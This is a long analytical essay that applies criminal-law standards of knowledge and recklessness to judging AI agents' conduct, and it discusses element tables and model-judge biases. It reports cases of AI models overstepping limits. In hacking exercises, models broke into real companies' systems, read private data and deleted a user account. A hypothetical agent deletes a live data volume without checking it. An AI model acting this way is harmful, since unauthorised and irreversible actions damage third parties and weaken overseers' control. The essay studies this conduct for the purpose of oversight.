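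By this standard, the internal research model did not know that its targets were real until it recognised the company. The PyPI case is "undetermined" for Mythos 5. Its reasoning and the effect of the unambiguous line suggest it did not know, but the contradictory answers and the internal readings leave some doubt. The maintainer case is also "undetermined", because the reruns mostly show how the model behaves when someone makes the facts clearer than they originally were.

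In the deletion case, knowledge is easier to rule out. The question is whether the agent knew, when it sent its command, that "orders-old" held data still in use. The agent hadn't listed the contents, and its only evidence was a name that suggested the opposite, so it did not know. "Probably unused" is consistent with this, because it means the agent thought the volume was more likely unused than not.

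The same words count against wilful blindness. If the agent sincerely thought the volume was probably unused, it wasn't aware of a high probability that the volume was in use. The overseer could test this by asking 50 copies of the agent, restored to the point just before the command, how likely it was that the volume was in use. If most said between 10% and 30%, the words would look sincere. If most said 90%, "probably unused" would look more like an excuse, and the overseer should write "undetermined" for wilful blindness. There is also no sign that the agent skipped the check to stay ignorant.

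The result would be less clear if an earlier tool output had shown the order system writing to "orders-old". The agent might have missed one line among two hundred, or it might have seen the line and dismissed it. If nearly all fresh copies noticed the line, the agent probably could have known, but that wouldn't prove that it did. If the agent had mentioned the line in its reasoning just before the command, the overseer could answer "yes", unless the agent then sincerely discounted it, for example because it thought the log was a month old. If the agent never mentioned the line in its reasoning and its answers varied, the overseer would mark the row "undetermined".

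The overseers need to decide separately whether the agent knew it lacked permission. It had read the instruction to clear old files, so it knew how the company had worded the task. If they found that permission was missing only because of their own rule about irreversible actions, and nobody had given the agent that rule, the agent can't have known it was breaking the rule.

None of these answers defeats the harm finding, because the table for the deletion case requires only recklessness.

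## Judging recklessness, and the case for an objective standard

An agent can be reckless about a fact that it doesn't know. It only has to be aware of a substantial risk that the fact is true and go ahead without a good enough reason. Because a suspicion can be enough, recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge. But the overseer also has to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and no evidence in the trajectory or on the server can settle that.

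### The four parts of recklessness

The *Model Penal Code*'s definition contains four questions. The table applies them to the risk that "orders-old" was still in use.

| Question | Kind of question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the agent aware of the risk? | Fact | The words "probably unused"; answers from restored copies of the agent |
| How large was the risk? | Fact | How often volumes with similar names turn out to be in use; what their data is worth |
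| Was the risk unjustifiable? | Value judgement | What the agent stood to gain; what a safer method would have cost |
| Was disregarding it a gross departure from proper conduct? | Value judgement | What careful engineers do before deleting a volume |

The size of a risk depends on what the observer knows. Robinson points out that someone who knew everything would see no risks, because a harm either will happen or it won't. Under the Code, risk depends on the circumstances known to the actor, so the overseer should estimate how likely it was that the volume was live, given what the agent had seen. If 30 of the company's last 200 volumes with "old" in their names were in use, the probability is about 15%. Whether the agent was aware of that risk depends on its own estimate, which may be different. An agent that put the chance at one in a thousand was not aware of a 15% risk, and was at most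 negligent.

Even whether a risk is "substantial" depends on how serious the harm is as well as how likely it is. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) cites *People v. Hall*, a Colorado case from 2000 in which the court gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial although the chance is only one in six, whereas a much higher chance of a trivial harm probably isn't. An overseer therefore can't set a single probability threshold for every kind of harm.

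The Code's drafters knew they had left a value judgement in the definition. Ginther and colleagues quote the commentary, in which the drafters accept this difficulty "frankly" and leave the jury to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

Splitting the question "Was the risk unjustifiable?" further moves the value judgement into the choice of numbers without removing it. A model judge could estimate how likely the loss was, how bad it would be, what the agent would gain, and what a safer method would cost. A solver could then apply a rule such as "unjustifiable if the expected loss is more than ten times the cost of checking". But somebody has to choose the ten, and decide whether a customer's missing wedding dress counts for more than its price. Splitting the question is still useful because it lets two judges who disagree see exactly where they disagree.

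### A 15% chance and a ten-second check

Suppose most of the restored copies estimate about a 15% chance that the volume was live. The agent had also written "probably unused" without being asked, which is better evidence that it had the risk in mind than an answer to a direct question would be. The overseer can reasonably find that the agent was aware of the risk.

A 15% chance of losing $40,000 is an average loss of $6,000 per deletion. Listing the volume's contents takes about ten seconds. Even at an engineer's rate of $100 an hour, that check costs about 28 cents, less than a twenty-thousandth of the average loss. The value of the disk space hardly matters, because the agent could have had the same space ten seconds later. American judges sometimes make a similar comparison in civil negligence cases, following a 1947 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand asked whether the cost of a precaution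 was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

The table varies the chance and the cost of checking. It assumes that a check always reveals any live data and that nobody has a backup.

| Chance that the volume is live | Cost of checking | Average loss that a check prevents | Was it reckless to skip the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28 cents | $6,000 | Nearly every judge would say yes |
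| 15% | $800, a day of an engineer's time | $6,000 | The risk looks unjustifiable, but judges may disagree about whether taking it was a *gross* departure |
| 2% | $800 | $800 | Reasonable judges would disagree, since the two amounts are equal |
| 0.1% | 28 cents | $40 | The arithmetic favours checking, but some judges would not call the risk substantial |
| 0.1% | $800 | $40 | No |

The fourth row is the hardest. The Code's commentary suggests that a smaller risk might be enough for recklessness when the actor has no justification for running it, and saving ten seconds is a very poor justification. But people take one-in-a-thousand risks all day without considering themselves reckless.

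The answer may also depend on what the judge treats as a single act. An agent that deletes 400 such volumes without checking has about a 33% chance of destroying at least one that is live. The effort of checking rises in proportion, so weighing the risk against that effort gives the same result for the whole job as for one volume. But the risk looks much larger to a judge who considers the whole job than to one who considers each deletion separately.

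A risk of 15% could also be justified. If checking took an hour, and a full disk was about to take the company's shop offline at a cost of $20,000, deleting the volume at once might be the sensible choice. The agent would be like a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation because waiting is worse.

The table for the deletion case requires recklessness in three rows, and the 15% figure covers only whether the data was in use. The company loses its orders permanently only if no other copy exists. If the agent assumed that nine in ten live volumes have a backup, it was aware of only a 1.5% chance of permanent loss, or an expected loss of $600. That is still about two thousand times the cost of the check, so most judges would probably call the deletion reckless, though with less confidence.

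The evidence of recklessness is even weaker in the permission row. Nothing in the agent's reasoning suggests that it wondered whether the company wanted to be asked. The overseer could put that question to the restored copies, but until then the answer is "undetermined". The claim that any competent agent would have wondered supports a finding of negligence, not recklessness.

### Saying in advance which risks are prohibited

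Robinson drafts definitions of a "prohibited risk" to separate the rule of conduct from the question of blame. Under one, a risk is prohibited if the harm is so likely and so serious that a reasonable person would not think the circumstances justified the risk. The less likely the harm, the worse it must be before the law forbids the risk. The benefit also matters, so using dynamite may be acceptable to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club.

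Robinson shows why the separation matters with the example of a road past a school. The speed limit is 30 miles per hour when the children are outside and 50 when they are not. A driver thinks the children are outside but goes past at 50 anyway. They are in fact in class, but he hits and kills a pupil who has skipped school. Under the Code, the driver is guilty of manslaughter because he consciously disregarded the risk he thought he was taking. Robinson objects that the driver kept to a permitted speed and never created a prohibited risk, so he should be liable for an attempt at most.

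An agent could be in the same position. Suppose the company's records showed that volumes named "old" are almost always empty, but the agent thought there was a 15% chance that this one was live and deleted it anyway. The overseer should record that the company faced very little risk and that the agent was willing to take a large one. A single label of "reckless" would hide this difference, which matters because the agent needs attention even though the company's rules may be fine.

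Defining the prohibited risks in advance also protects against hindsight bias. Robinson cites research showing that once a harm has happened, people overestimate how likely it was. If nobody defined the risk in advance, the overseer can show judges the trajectory only up to the delete command and ask whether they would have let the agent continue. Some trajectories should come from runs where the volume turned out to be empty, so that judges can't assume a disaster.

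The road sign still reflects a value judgement, since someone had to weigh drivers' time against children's safety, but that person did so once, for every driver, before anyone was hurt. Robinson accepts that a criminal code can do little more than list the relevant factors, because it has to cover everything from driving to handling explosives. A company can be more exact about its own servers. For example, it could require a check on any volume that a program has written to in the past 90 days.

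### The wrong company

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 took a risk with the data of a real company. In a hacking exercise, the model had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, it attacked the intended target about 1,800 times without success, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of that company's users, read private data and deleted a user's account. Its instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to attack. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the exercise.

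When researchers paused the run and asked whether the company was real, the model said yes in 89% of answers and was unsure in the rest. It also said that it was authorised to access the system in 75% of answers, and was again unsure in the rest. Asked what the system was, it gave these probabilities on average:

- 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers
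- 27% that someone had built it for the exercise
- 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise

A one-in-four chance of breaking into a company's systems without its consent is a substantial risk, and winning a practice exercise does not justify it. A human security tester who attacked a company because its name looked right would have departed grossly from professional standards. So three of the four questions are fairly easy to answer.

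Awareness is the difficult element to establish. The 25% figure came from asking the model, which rarely raised the subject unprompted. Anthropic reran key moments, and in only 1.5% of the reruns the model's reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether the model had permission. When researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It could evidently work this out when asked, but it seems not to have considered it on its own.

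Anthropic also edited the record to see what would stop the attack.

| What the researchers added | Reruns with any action against the company | Reruns in which it scanned the system, changed data or tried to get around a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
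| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that it lacked authority made a large difference to what Opus 4.7 did. More evidence that the company was real had no clear effect, unsurprisingly, since the model already thought it was. We would expect these results from an agent that had not thought about permission and changed course when something made it think. Mythos 5, by contrast, acted outside its exercise about as often after technical evidence had made it admit that its target might be real as it did before.

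They don't rule out recklessness, however. The banner raised the risk that the attack was unauthorised from 25% to near-certainty, and a reckless agent might accept the lower risk but refuse the higher one. Researchers could separate the two explanations with weaker hints, such as a note saying that one in four systems on the network belonged to outsiders. A model that read the note and carried on as before would be disregarding a risk it had been told about. The same test would work in the deletion case, with a line in the record stating what share of "old" volumes are live. The existing evidence supports negligence about permission better than it supports recklessness.

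Anthropic nevertheless calls the conduct reckless. It defines recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task", which is a tendency of the model, whereas legal recklessness is a state of mind at the time of one act. Unlike the legal definition, Anthropic's doesn't require the model to have noticed the risk, or the benefit to have been too small to justify it.

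Another incident shows how much the wider definition can cover. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a configuration mistake stopped it. It then broke into an outsider's machine. The model never questioned its authority in its reasoning, and it mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages. Anthropic takes these omissions as a sign that the model was not considering the possible harm carefully, and in legal terms, failing to consider a risk is negligence.

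The wider meaning suits a developer, who wants to find and fix dangerous tendencies whether or not the model notices the danger. But an overseer should not copy Anthropic's finding of recklessness into an element table, because the table uses a narrower meaning.

### Telling knowledge from recklessness

Juries have to place a defendant in one of the Code's categories, and their choice can greatly affect the sentence. In Colorado, a person who kills someone knowingly can go to prison for up to 48 years, while a person who kills recklessly may get only probation. Experiments suggest that ordinary people are not very good at telling knowledge from recklessness.

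For *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues wrote 30 short stories about a man called John who does something harmful or potentially harmful, such as leaving planks of wood on a bike trail. Each story had five versions, differing only in John's state of mind. In one experiment, 201 people read one version of each story, with the legal definitions on the screen, and chose the one that fitted John's state of mind. Other groups among the study's 1,326 participants rated how much punishment John deserved.

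Ginther and colleagues repeated the work with 1,613 new participants and clearer definitions. The table combines the sorting results from 2011 with the punishment ratings from 2014.

| John's state of mind | Participants who identified it correctly (2011) | Average punishment, from 0 to 9 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | 4.9 |
| Recklessness | 40% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 3.4 |
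| Blameless | 88% | 1.4 |

Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time, so people did better than chance even on recklessness. Nine criminal law professors read all 150 versions to check the wording, and they were right 84% of the time.

Better wording helped participants recognize recklessness. With the new definitions, they identified 47% of the reckless versions, and 59% when Ginther and colleagues also changed how the stories described the risk. For example, when John "realizes there is some risk", 70% of participants correctly called him reckless, compared with 42% when he "realizes it is very likely" that harm will follow. That makes sense, because recklessness and knowledge differ mainly in how likely the actor thinks the harm is. Even so, most of the remaining mistakes were to call a reckless act a knowing one.

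Participants who could tell the categories apart more easily still punished recklessness and knowledge about equally. They seem to have noticed the difference but thought it didn't matter much, at least when John had no good reason to take the risk.

These experiments made recklessness easier to judge than it usually is. The stories stated what John was thinking, which witnesses and trajectories can't be relied on to reveal. John never had a good excuse in the reckless versions, and Ginther and colleagues removed the word "unjustified" from their new definitions. The improvement from 40% to 59% is therefore evidence about judging awareness and the size of the risk, not about the two value judgements. The stories also concerned only results, so people might do better or worse with circumstances such as who owns a file.

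A company that uses model judges could test them on the same stories, though new stories on the same pattern would be a fairer test because both papers print the full set and a model may have seen it in training. If a judge confuses knowledge with recklessness as often as people do, the overseer should rely on the probability the agent assigned to the harm and give little weight to the judge's label.

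There is some evidence that knowledge and recklessness differ in the brain. In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares and colleagues (2017) used machine learning on brain scans to predict which state a person was in, and report high accuracy. The predictions depended on how large the risks were and how much participants knew about them. In *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, Jones, Montague and Yaffe (2020) explain the experiment for lawyers and add that the order in which people received the information also mattered.

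No court could use this method on a past crime, since nobody scans a defendant at the moment of the act. But researchers can recompute an open model's internal activity at any step of a saved run. They could train a classifier on runs where they told the model the exact probability of harm, then apply it to a run under investigation. Nobody knows yet whether such a classifier would still be accurate on a long, messy trajectory.

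### Judging the company by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, so a law that depends on intention might let everyone who uses the programs escape liability. They would set aside what the agent was thinking and hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, which compare conduct with an outside measure. A court could also presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

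Besides convenience, there is a good argument for an objective standard. Rules about mental states exist partly to protect human freedom. In American libel law, for example, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule keeps fear of lawsuits from silencing people who discuss public affairs. A language model that invents a crime and attributes it to a politician has no freedom of speech to protect, and fear of a lawsuit can't silence it. Ayres and Balkin therefore compare the model to a defective product. Treating it as one gives everyone in the chain of production a reason to make it safer, for instance by adding filters.

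An objective standard is also easier to apply to the available evidence. To judge what the agent was aware of in the deletion case, an overseer has to interpret two words of its reasoning and the answers of restored copies, but can judge whether the company took reasonable care by looking at its settings. The company let an agent delete whole volumes while the backup was off, and its instructions didn't define "old files". Keeping deleted volumes for a week before erasing them would have saved the orders, whatever the agent thought.

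The standard can also apply to thousands of runs at once. In copyright disputes, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of examining each output separately. A similar test could apply to the safeguards of a company whose agents delete ten thousand volumes a month.

But a reasonable-care standard removes only the question of awareness from the four questions about recklessness. A judge still has to decide how large the risk was, whether a week of extra storage was worth the money, and how far the company fell short. Strict liability removes those questions too. Paragraph (C) of the federal computer-damage law takes this approach, since it requires no mental state for the damage. The drawback is that a company may have to pay even after doing everything anyone could sensibly ask of it.

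Judging only the company would also hide differences between agents. For example, one agent might list a volume's contents, see a faulty report that the volume is empty, and delete the volume. Another might read "live orders, do not delete" and delete the volume anyway. The loss and the company's safeguards are the same in both cases, so an objective judgement of the company could be the same too. Yet the company should repair the tool that produced the report after the honest mistake, and take the agent out of service after the disregarded warning. If both runs have the same label, whoever reads the totals can't tell which response is needed. People in Ginther and colleagues' experiment made a similar distinction when they punished John much more for a risk he had noticed than for one he had missed.

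English law once used an objective test for recklessness. From the early 1980s, under *R v Caldwell*, a person who damaged property could be reckless without having thought of the risk, as long as it would have been obvious to a reasonable person. A court reluctantly applied the rule to a tired 14-year-old girl of low intelligence who had burned down a garden shed without foreseeing the danger. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, abandoned the rule in *R v G*. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a shop, expecting them to burn out, and caused about £1 million of damage.

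Ayres and Balkin could fairly reply that the rule was unjust to children and that a language model can't suffer that kind of injustice. This is a good reason not to worry about unfairness to the agent, but the overseer still loses the information. The overseer should therefore use an objective standard to decide who pays and make a separate finding about what the agent noticed.

That finding can also help show whether the company took care. A developer may have no reason to expect an agent to ignore warnings if it never did so in thorough testing. But if the developer saw the agent read warnings and then delete volumes in 5 of 50 tests, and released it without fixing the problem, the developer itself would have consciously disregarded the risk.

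## Combining the findings into a verdict

An overseer who has filled in every row of an element table still has to combine the answers. In criminal law every element is necessary, so one firm "no" defeats the charge. Many scoring systems for language models add up points instead. Under such a system, an agent that deleted a volume with permission could meet four elements out of five and score 80% for harm, even though the permission defeats the finding. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that simple addition gives false credit because it ignores that some criteria matter only if others hold.

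### Five elements at 90%

Suppose a finding has five elements and the overseer is 90% sure of each. If the elements are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To be 90% sure of the whole finding, the overseer would need to be about 98% sure of each element.

The same multiplication limits how much harm a judge can catch. If a model judge recognises each true element 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will answer yes to all five in only 77% of the runs where the harm happened. It will also make few false findings. If it wrongly accepts a false element 5% of the time, a run with one false element will be wrongly judged harmful about 4% of the time, and a run with two about 0.2% of the time. Missing some real harm to avoid false findings suits a criminal court better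 than a company looking for lost data.

Elements of the same event are rarely independent, though. If "orders-old" was in use, its deletion is more likely to have cost the company money. The overseer should multiply the probability of the first fact by the probability of the second *given the first*. If the volume was 90% likely to be in use, and a loss was 98% likely if it was, the probability of both is 88%. If five elements are each 90% likely and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 50%, if no two are ever false together, to 90%, if they are always false together.

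### The conjunction paradox

Legal theorists have argued about this arithmetic for decades, mostly about civil trials, where a claimant has to show that each element is more likely than not to be true. If three independent elements each have a 60% probability, the claimant meets that standard and seems to win, even though the probability that all three are true is only 21.6%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* includes this conjunction problem among the challenges to explaining legal proof in terms of probability.

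Clermont notes in *Death of Paradox* that the problem gets worse as the number of elements grows. Two independent elements must each be about 71% likely before the pair is more likely than not, and five must each be about 87% likely. An overseer could therefore lower the combined probability by splitting "no permission" into "no technical access" and "no consent" and giving each half the probability the whole row had. Those probabilities would be wrong, because splitting a row doesn't change what happened.

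*Common Sense on Standards of Proof* avoids the paradox by not multiplying the elements' probabilities. It treats a belief as a degree of truth instead of as betting odds, so a claim is as strong as its weakest element, and three elements at 60% make a claim at 60%. That may describe how jurors think, but it would mislead an overseer who judges many runs. If three independent elements each have a 60% chance of being true, only about 216 of 1,000 such runs would be real cases of harm.

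In *The Conjunction Problem*, Schwartz and Sober keep ordinary probability but reject the assumption that proving each element is enough to prove the whole claim. They argue that each element must be proved, but that nothing in logic or in most jury instructions stops the jury from also requiring the whole claim to meet the standard. Under another theory, relative plausibility, jurors compare the two sides' explanations as wholes. Schwartz and Sober argue in *What is Relative Plausibility?* that this doesn't avoid the conjunction problem.

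A known weakness of judging whole stories is that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than one of its own parts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a comparison in which people made this mistake in 58.5% of judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8%.

Schwartz and Sober's solution is the most useful for an overseer, who can set one threshold for each row and another for the whole finding. A table with five rows at 90% would meet the row threshold but might not meet the overall one. At the level of certainty that criminal courts expect, the difference between row and overall certainty is small, because five independent elements at 99% each still give about 95% for the whole finding.

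### Errors that judges share

If a judge's misses on different elements all fall in the same long, confusing runs, it may catch as many as 95% of real harms instead of 77%. But a second judge adds very little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Both kinds of model judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already assessed. The language models repeated 96.0% of the errors about which one decision model was most confident, and 86.5% of those about which the other was most confident. If the mistakes had been independent, the expected rates would have been 50.3% and 47.9%.

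Shared errors can make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose two judges are each wrong about permission in 10% of runs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of runs, but if the second repeats nine-tenths of the first's errors, both are wrong in 9%. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test agent runs, where the overlap may differ. Still, an overseer who has one model's answer will usually learn more from a server log than from another model.

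Voting causes a further problem. *Jury Voting Paradoxes* describes it in trials where jurors answer separate questions and a judge draws the legal conclusion. The table shows how the same problem could occur with three model judges.

| Judge | No permission | Reckless | Caused the loss | All three elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
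| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that takes a majority vote on each element would find harm even though no judge thinks the agent did harm, while one that takes a majority vote on the whole verdict would not. The overseer should choose between these rules in advance and have a person review any run where they give different verdicts.

### When one finding influences another

An element table works only if the judge decides each row on its own evidence, and people often don't. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, and 82% of those who read this story said he harmed it intentionally. When the side effect would *help* the environment instead, and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped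 it intentionally.

Blame affects judgements of causation too. In 1992 the psychologist Mark Alicke described a driver who speeds home and has an accident to which something else also contributes. Although his driving was the same in both versions of the story, people were more likely to name him as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

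The outcome can also change how people rate the decision that led to it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this outcome bias in 1988 with the case of a surgeon who chose an operation with a stated 8% risk of death. People thought worse of the decision if the patient died, even though the surgeon knew the same facts in both cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists several studies of a closely related bias, hindsight bias, in judges and jurors.

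Language models can learn the same habits. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave models 80 stories like Knobe's, half with a harmful side effect and half with a beneficial one. The models rated how intentionally the character had caused the side effect, from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The table includes ratings from an earlier study in which 22 people read 20 of the stories.

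| Who gave the ratings | Harmful side effect | Beneficial side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-27B before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-27B after fine-tuning | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

In the three main models, the researchers almost removed the gap by replacing one layer's activity with activity from the model before fine-tuning. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model might do better or recognise the famous stories.

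Some philosophers deny that Knobe's result shows a mistake, because the ordinary word "intentionally" may include a moral judgement. The overseer can avoid this dispute by leaving "intentionally" out of the table. The characters in these stories know about the side effect but don't aim at it, so under the *Model Penal Code* they act knowingly but not purposely, whether the effect is good or bad.

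Emotion may also affect how models assign blame. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering tended to assign more blame and punishment in stories about negligence when anger was induced in them. With reasoning switched off, the effect shrank or reversed in some models.

There is less evidence of outcome bias in model judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a similar fault called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks bad reasoning and checks only whether the final result is correct. A judge with this fault would probably excuse an agent that deleted a volume without checking its contents if the volume turned out to be empty. Jhang cites a study of clinical timelines in which models' judgements shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

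### Keeping the rows separate

Even without a moral story, a model may answer a question differently when other questions appear beside it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a test in which models assessed medical conversations against up to ten criteria, first one at a time and then all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same answer both times on 89% of criteria, but all its answers matched in only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain much of this, because every model gave the same answer at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same test.

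A judge's general impression can also affect every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that model judges tend to give similar scores on different qualities even when some are clearly weaker. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) roughly halved the effect in essay marking by having the model score each quality in a separate call. He found no credible evidence that the effect was worse in models than in trained people, so replacing the model with a person may not help.

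The overseer should therefore send the judge each row in a separate call, without the answers to the other rows. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that showing a judge earlier scores can compromise its independence. For the mental-state rows, the overseer should also cut the trajectory off at the delete command to guard against hindsight bias.

An overseer can test for leakage by writing two endings for the same run. In one, "orders-old" is empty, and in the other it holds the only copy of the orders. A judge should give the same answer about what the agent noticed in both cases. Jhang's experiments suggest also comparing a judge that never sees the ending with one that sees it and is told to ignore it. If their answers differ, the instruction isn't enough and the overseer has to hide the ending.

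### Whether elements beat one overall verdict

Splitting a verdict into elements takes more work and creates more chances for mistakes, so it needs to bring some benefit. The best evidence on whether it does comes from models that predict court judgments.

In the JUREX-4E project, legal experts spent seven months writing four-element descriptions of 155 Chinese crimes. Liu and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions helped GPT-4o choose between easily confused charges, such as fraud and extortion, in 13,962 cases.

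| What GPT-4o received besides the facts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.7% |
| The text of the statute | 92.1% |
| Elements written by a model | 92.4% |
| Elements written by experts | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the law, and the experts' work added only one more point. Two methods that told the model to reason through the four elements, without saying what those elements consist of for each crime, scored only about 90% or 91%. An overseer therefore probably won't gain much by telling a judge to "consider act, circumstance, result and mental state", and is likely to gain more by specifying what counts as permission or loss.

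Choosing between two crimes is easier than deciding whether anyone committed one. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied the harder question. Their system goes through the three stages of German law (offence, unlawfulness and blame), which Korean law also uses. At each stage it works as follows:

1. The model gives an initial judgement as the judge. At the offence stage it also receives a short list of the person, the victim or target, the act and the mental state.
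2. The same model, now instructed to act as a defence lawyer, argues against that judgement.
3. The judge decides again, accepting only arguments that fit the facts.
4. If the defence succeeds, the system acquits and skips the remaining stages.

The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on Chinese cases. The innocent cases were real cases that a model had rewritten to make the defendant innocent. The last column averages the two error rates, so guessing would score 50%.

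| Method | Innocent people found guilty | Guilty people acquitted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 29.6% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Elements only | 56.1% | 21.8% | 38.9% |
| Three stages only | 17.9% | 78.2% | 48.0% |
| Elements and stages | 53.2% | 3.9% | 28.6% |
| Elements, stages and a defence lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% | 22.3% |

The overall verdict was no more accurate than chance. Listing the elements made the model more accurate on average but also much more likely to convict, perhaps because a list of act and intent looks like a case already proved. The defence lawyer corrected that tendency but also led the model to acquit about a third of the guilty. A neutral critic was less effective than the lawyer. On another set of cases, 56.4% of innocent people were still convicted with the critic, compared with 23.2% with the lawyer.

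Jeong and Lee also collected real Korean judgments, including 2,121 acquittals. On these judgments, adding the defence lawyer reduced Qwen's wrongful convictions from 84.5% to 16.7% but raised its wrongful acquittals from 10.0% to 31.3%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the full system barely reduced wrongful convictions (from 59.7% to 58.5%), so the defence lawyer may not help every model.

The lawyer is useful partly because prosecutors supply the descriptions of the facts. In a trajectory, the agent describes its own actions and may make them sound reasonable, as Mythos 5 did when it called real systems simulated. An overseer who reads mostly the agent's account might instead need a model to argue for the prosecution, or one for each side.

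On the Korean cases, Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 guilty people, 370 of them at the offence stage. In roughly 68% of those 370, its reasoning marked every element as present, but its final answer was still no. A program that combined the element answers would have avoided this mistake. FormalJudge, which uses a program to combine its facts, also did better than a plain model judge.

An overall verdict can still match people's labels closely. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a model judge a memory of labelled agent runs, each with an explanation of its label. For a new run, the system finds the three most similar examples and shows them to the judge. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the judge, the system performed about as well as an average human annotator.

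| Set of agent runs | Model judge with memory | Average single human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| AgentHarm | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| ASSEBench-Security | 93.2% | 94.3% |

Without the memory, the same model scored 81.2% on R-Judge. Using good examples may therefore be as accurate as using a table of elements for sorting runs into "safe" and "unsafe", and take less effort.

But these tests used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". If a person called a run unsafe because the agent lacked permission, and the judge called it unsafe because of a loss that never happened, the two still counted as agreeing. Scores also depended heavily on the labelling standard. Luo and colleagues labelled ambiguous runs once strictly and once leniently. Without the memory, GPT-4.1 scored 78.2% under the strict labels and 90.0% under the lenient ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.5% and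 74.1%. So we can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether a judge misread a run or applied a different standard.

### Measuring agreement for each element

The overseer needs human answers for each row to find out which rows a model judge can handle. Two people could label the same 200 runs without seeing each other's answers, choosing "yes", "no" or "undetermined" for every element. The overseer would then compare their answers with each other and with the model's, row by row.

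Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two people each answer yes to "the agent sent a delete command" in 95 of 100 runs and agree in 92. They would agree in about 90 by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.16. The sample should therefore include many runs where the right answer is no. The overseer should also record how often the two agree on the whole table, since they can agree on each row in most runs and still often disagree about the verdict.

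The direction of a judge's errors also matters. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study matched human markers' rankings of essays about equally well, but their average scores on the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A judge of agents could be similarly harsh about recklessness but accurate about everything else. For each row, the overseer should count wrong yeses and wrong noes separately.

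Asking a harsh judge the same question several times won't correct its harshness. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated answers made scores more stable but no more accurate, while comparing the scores with those people gave to 30 to 100 essays removed most of the correctable error. Updating a model could shift its scores by as much as 133 points. The overseer should therefore keep a small set of labelled runs and test the judge against them again whenever it changes.

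### Defences

In criminal law, a person may meet every element of an offence and still have a defence. Jeong and Lee's prompts treat defences separately by telling the judge to ignore self-defence while deciding whether the act fits the offence. This prevents sympathy for the person's reasons from affecting that decision. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the prosecution doesn't have to disprove a defence such as self-defence until there is some evidence for it. With the same rule, an overseer of AI agents wouldn't have to refute every possible defence.

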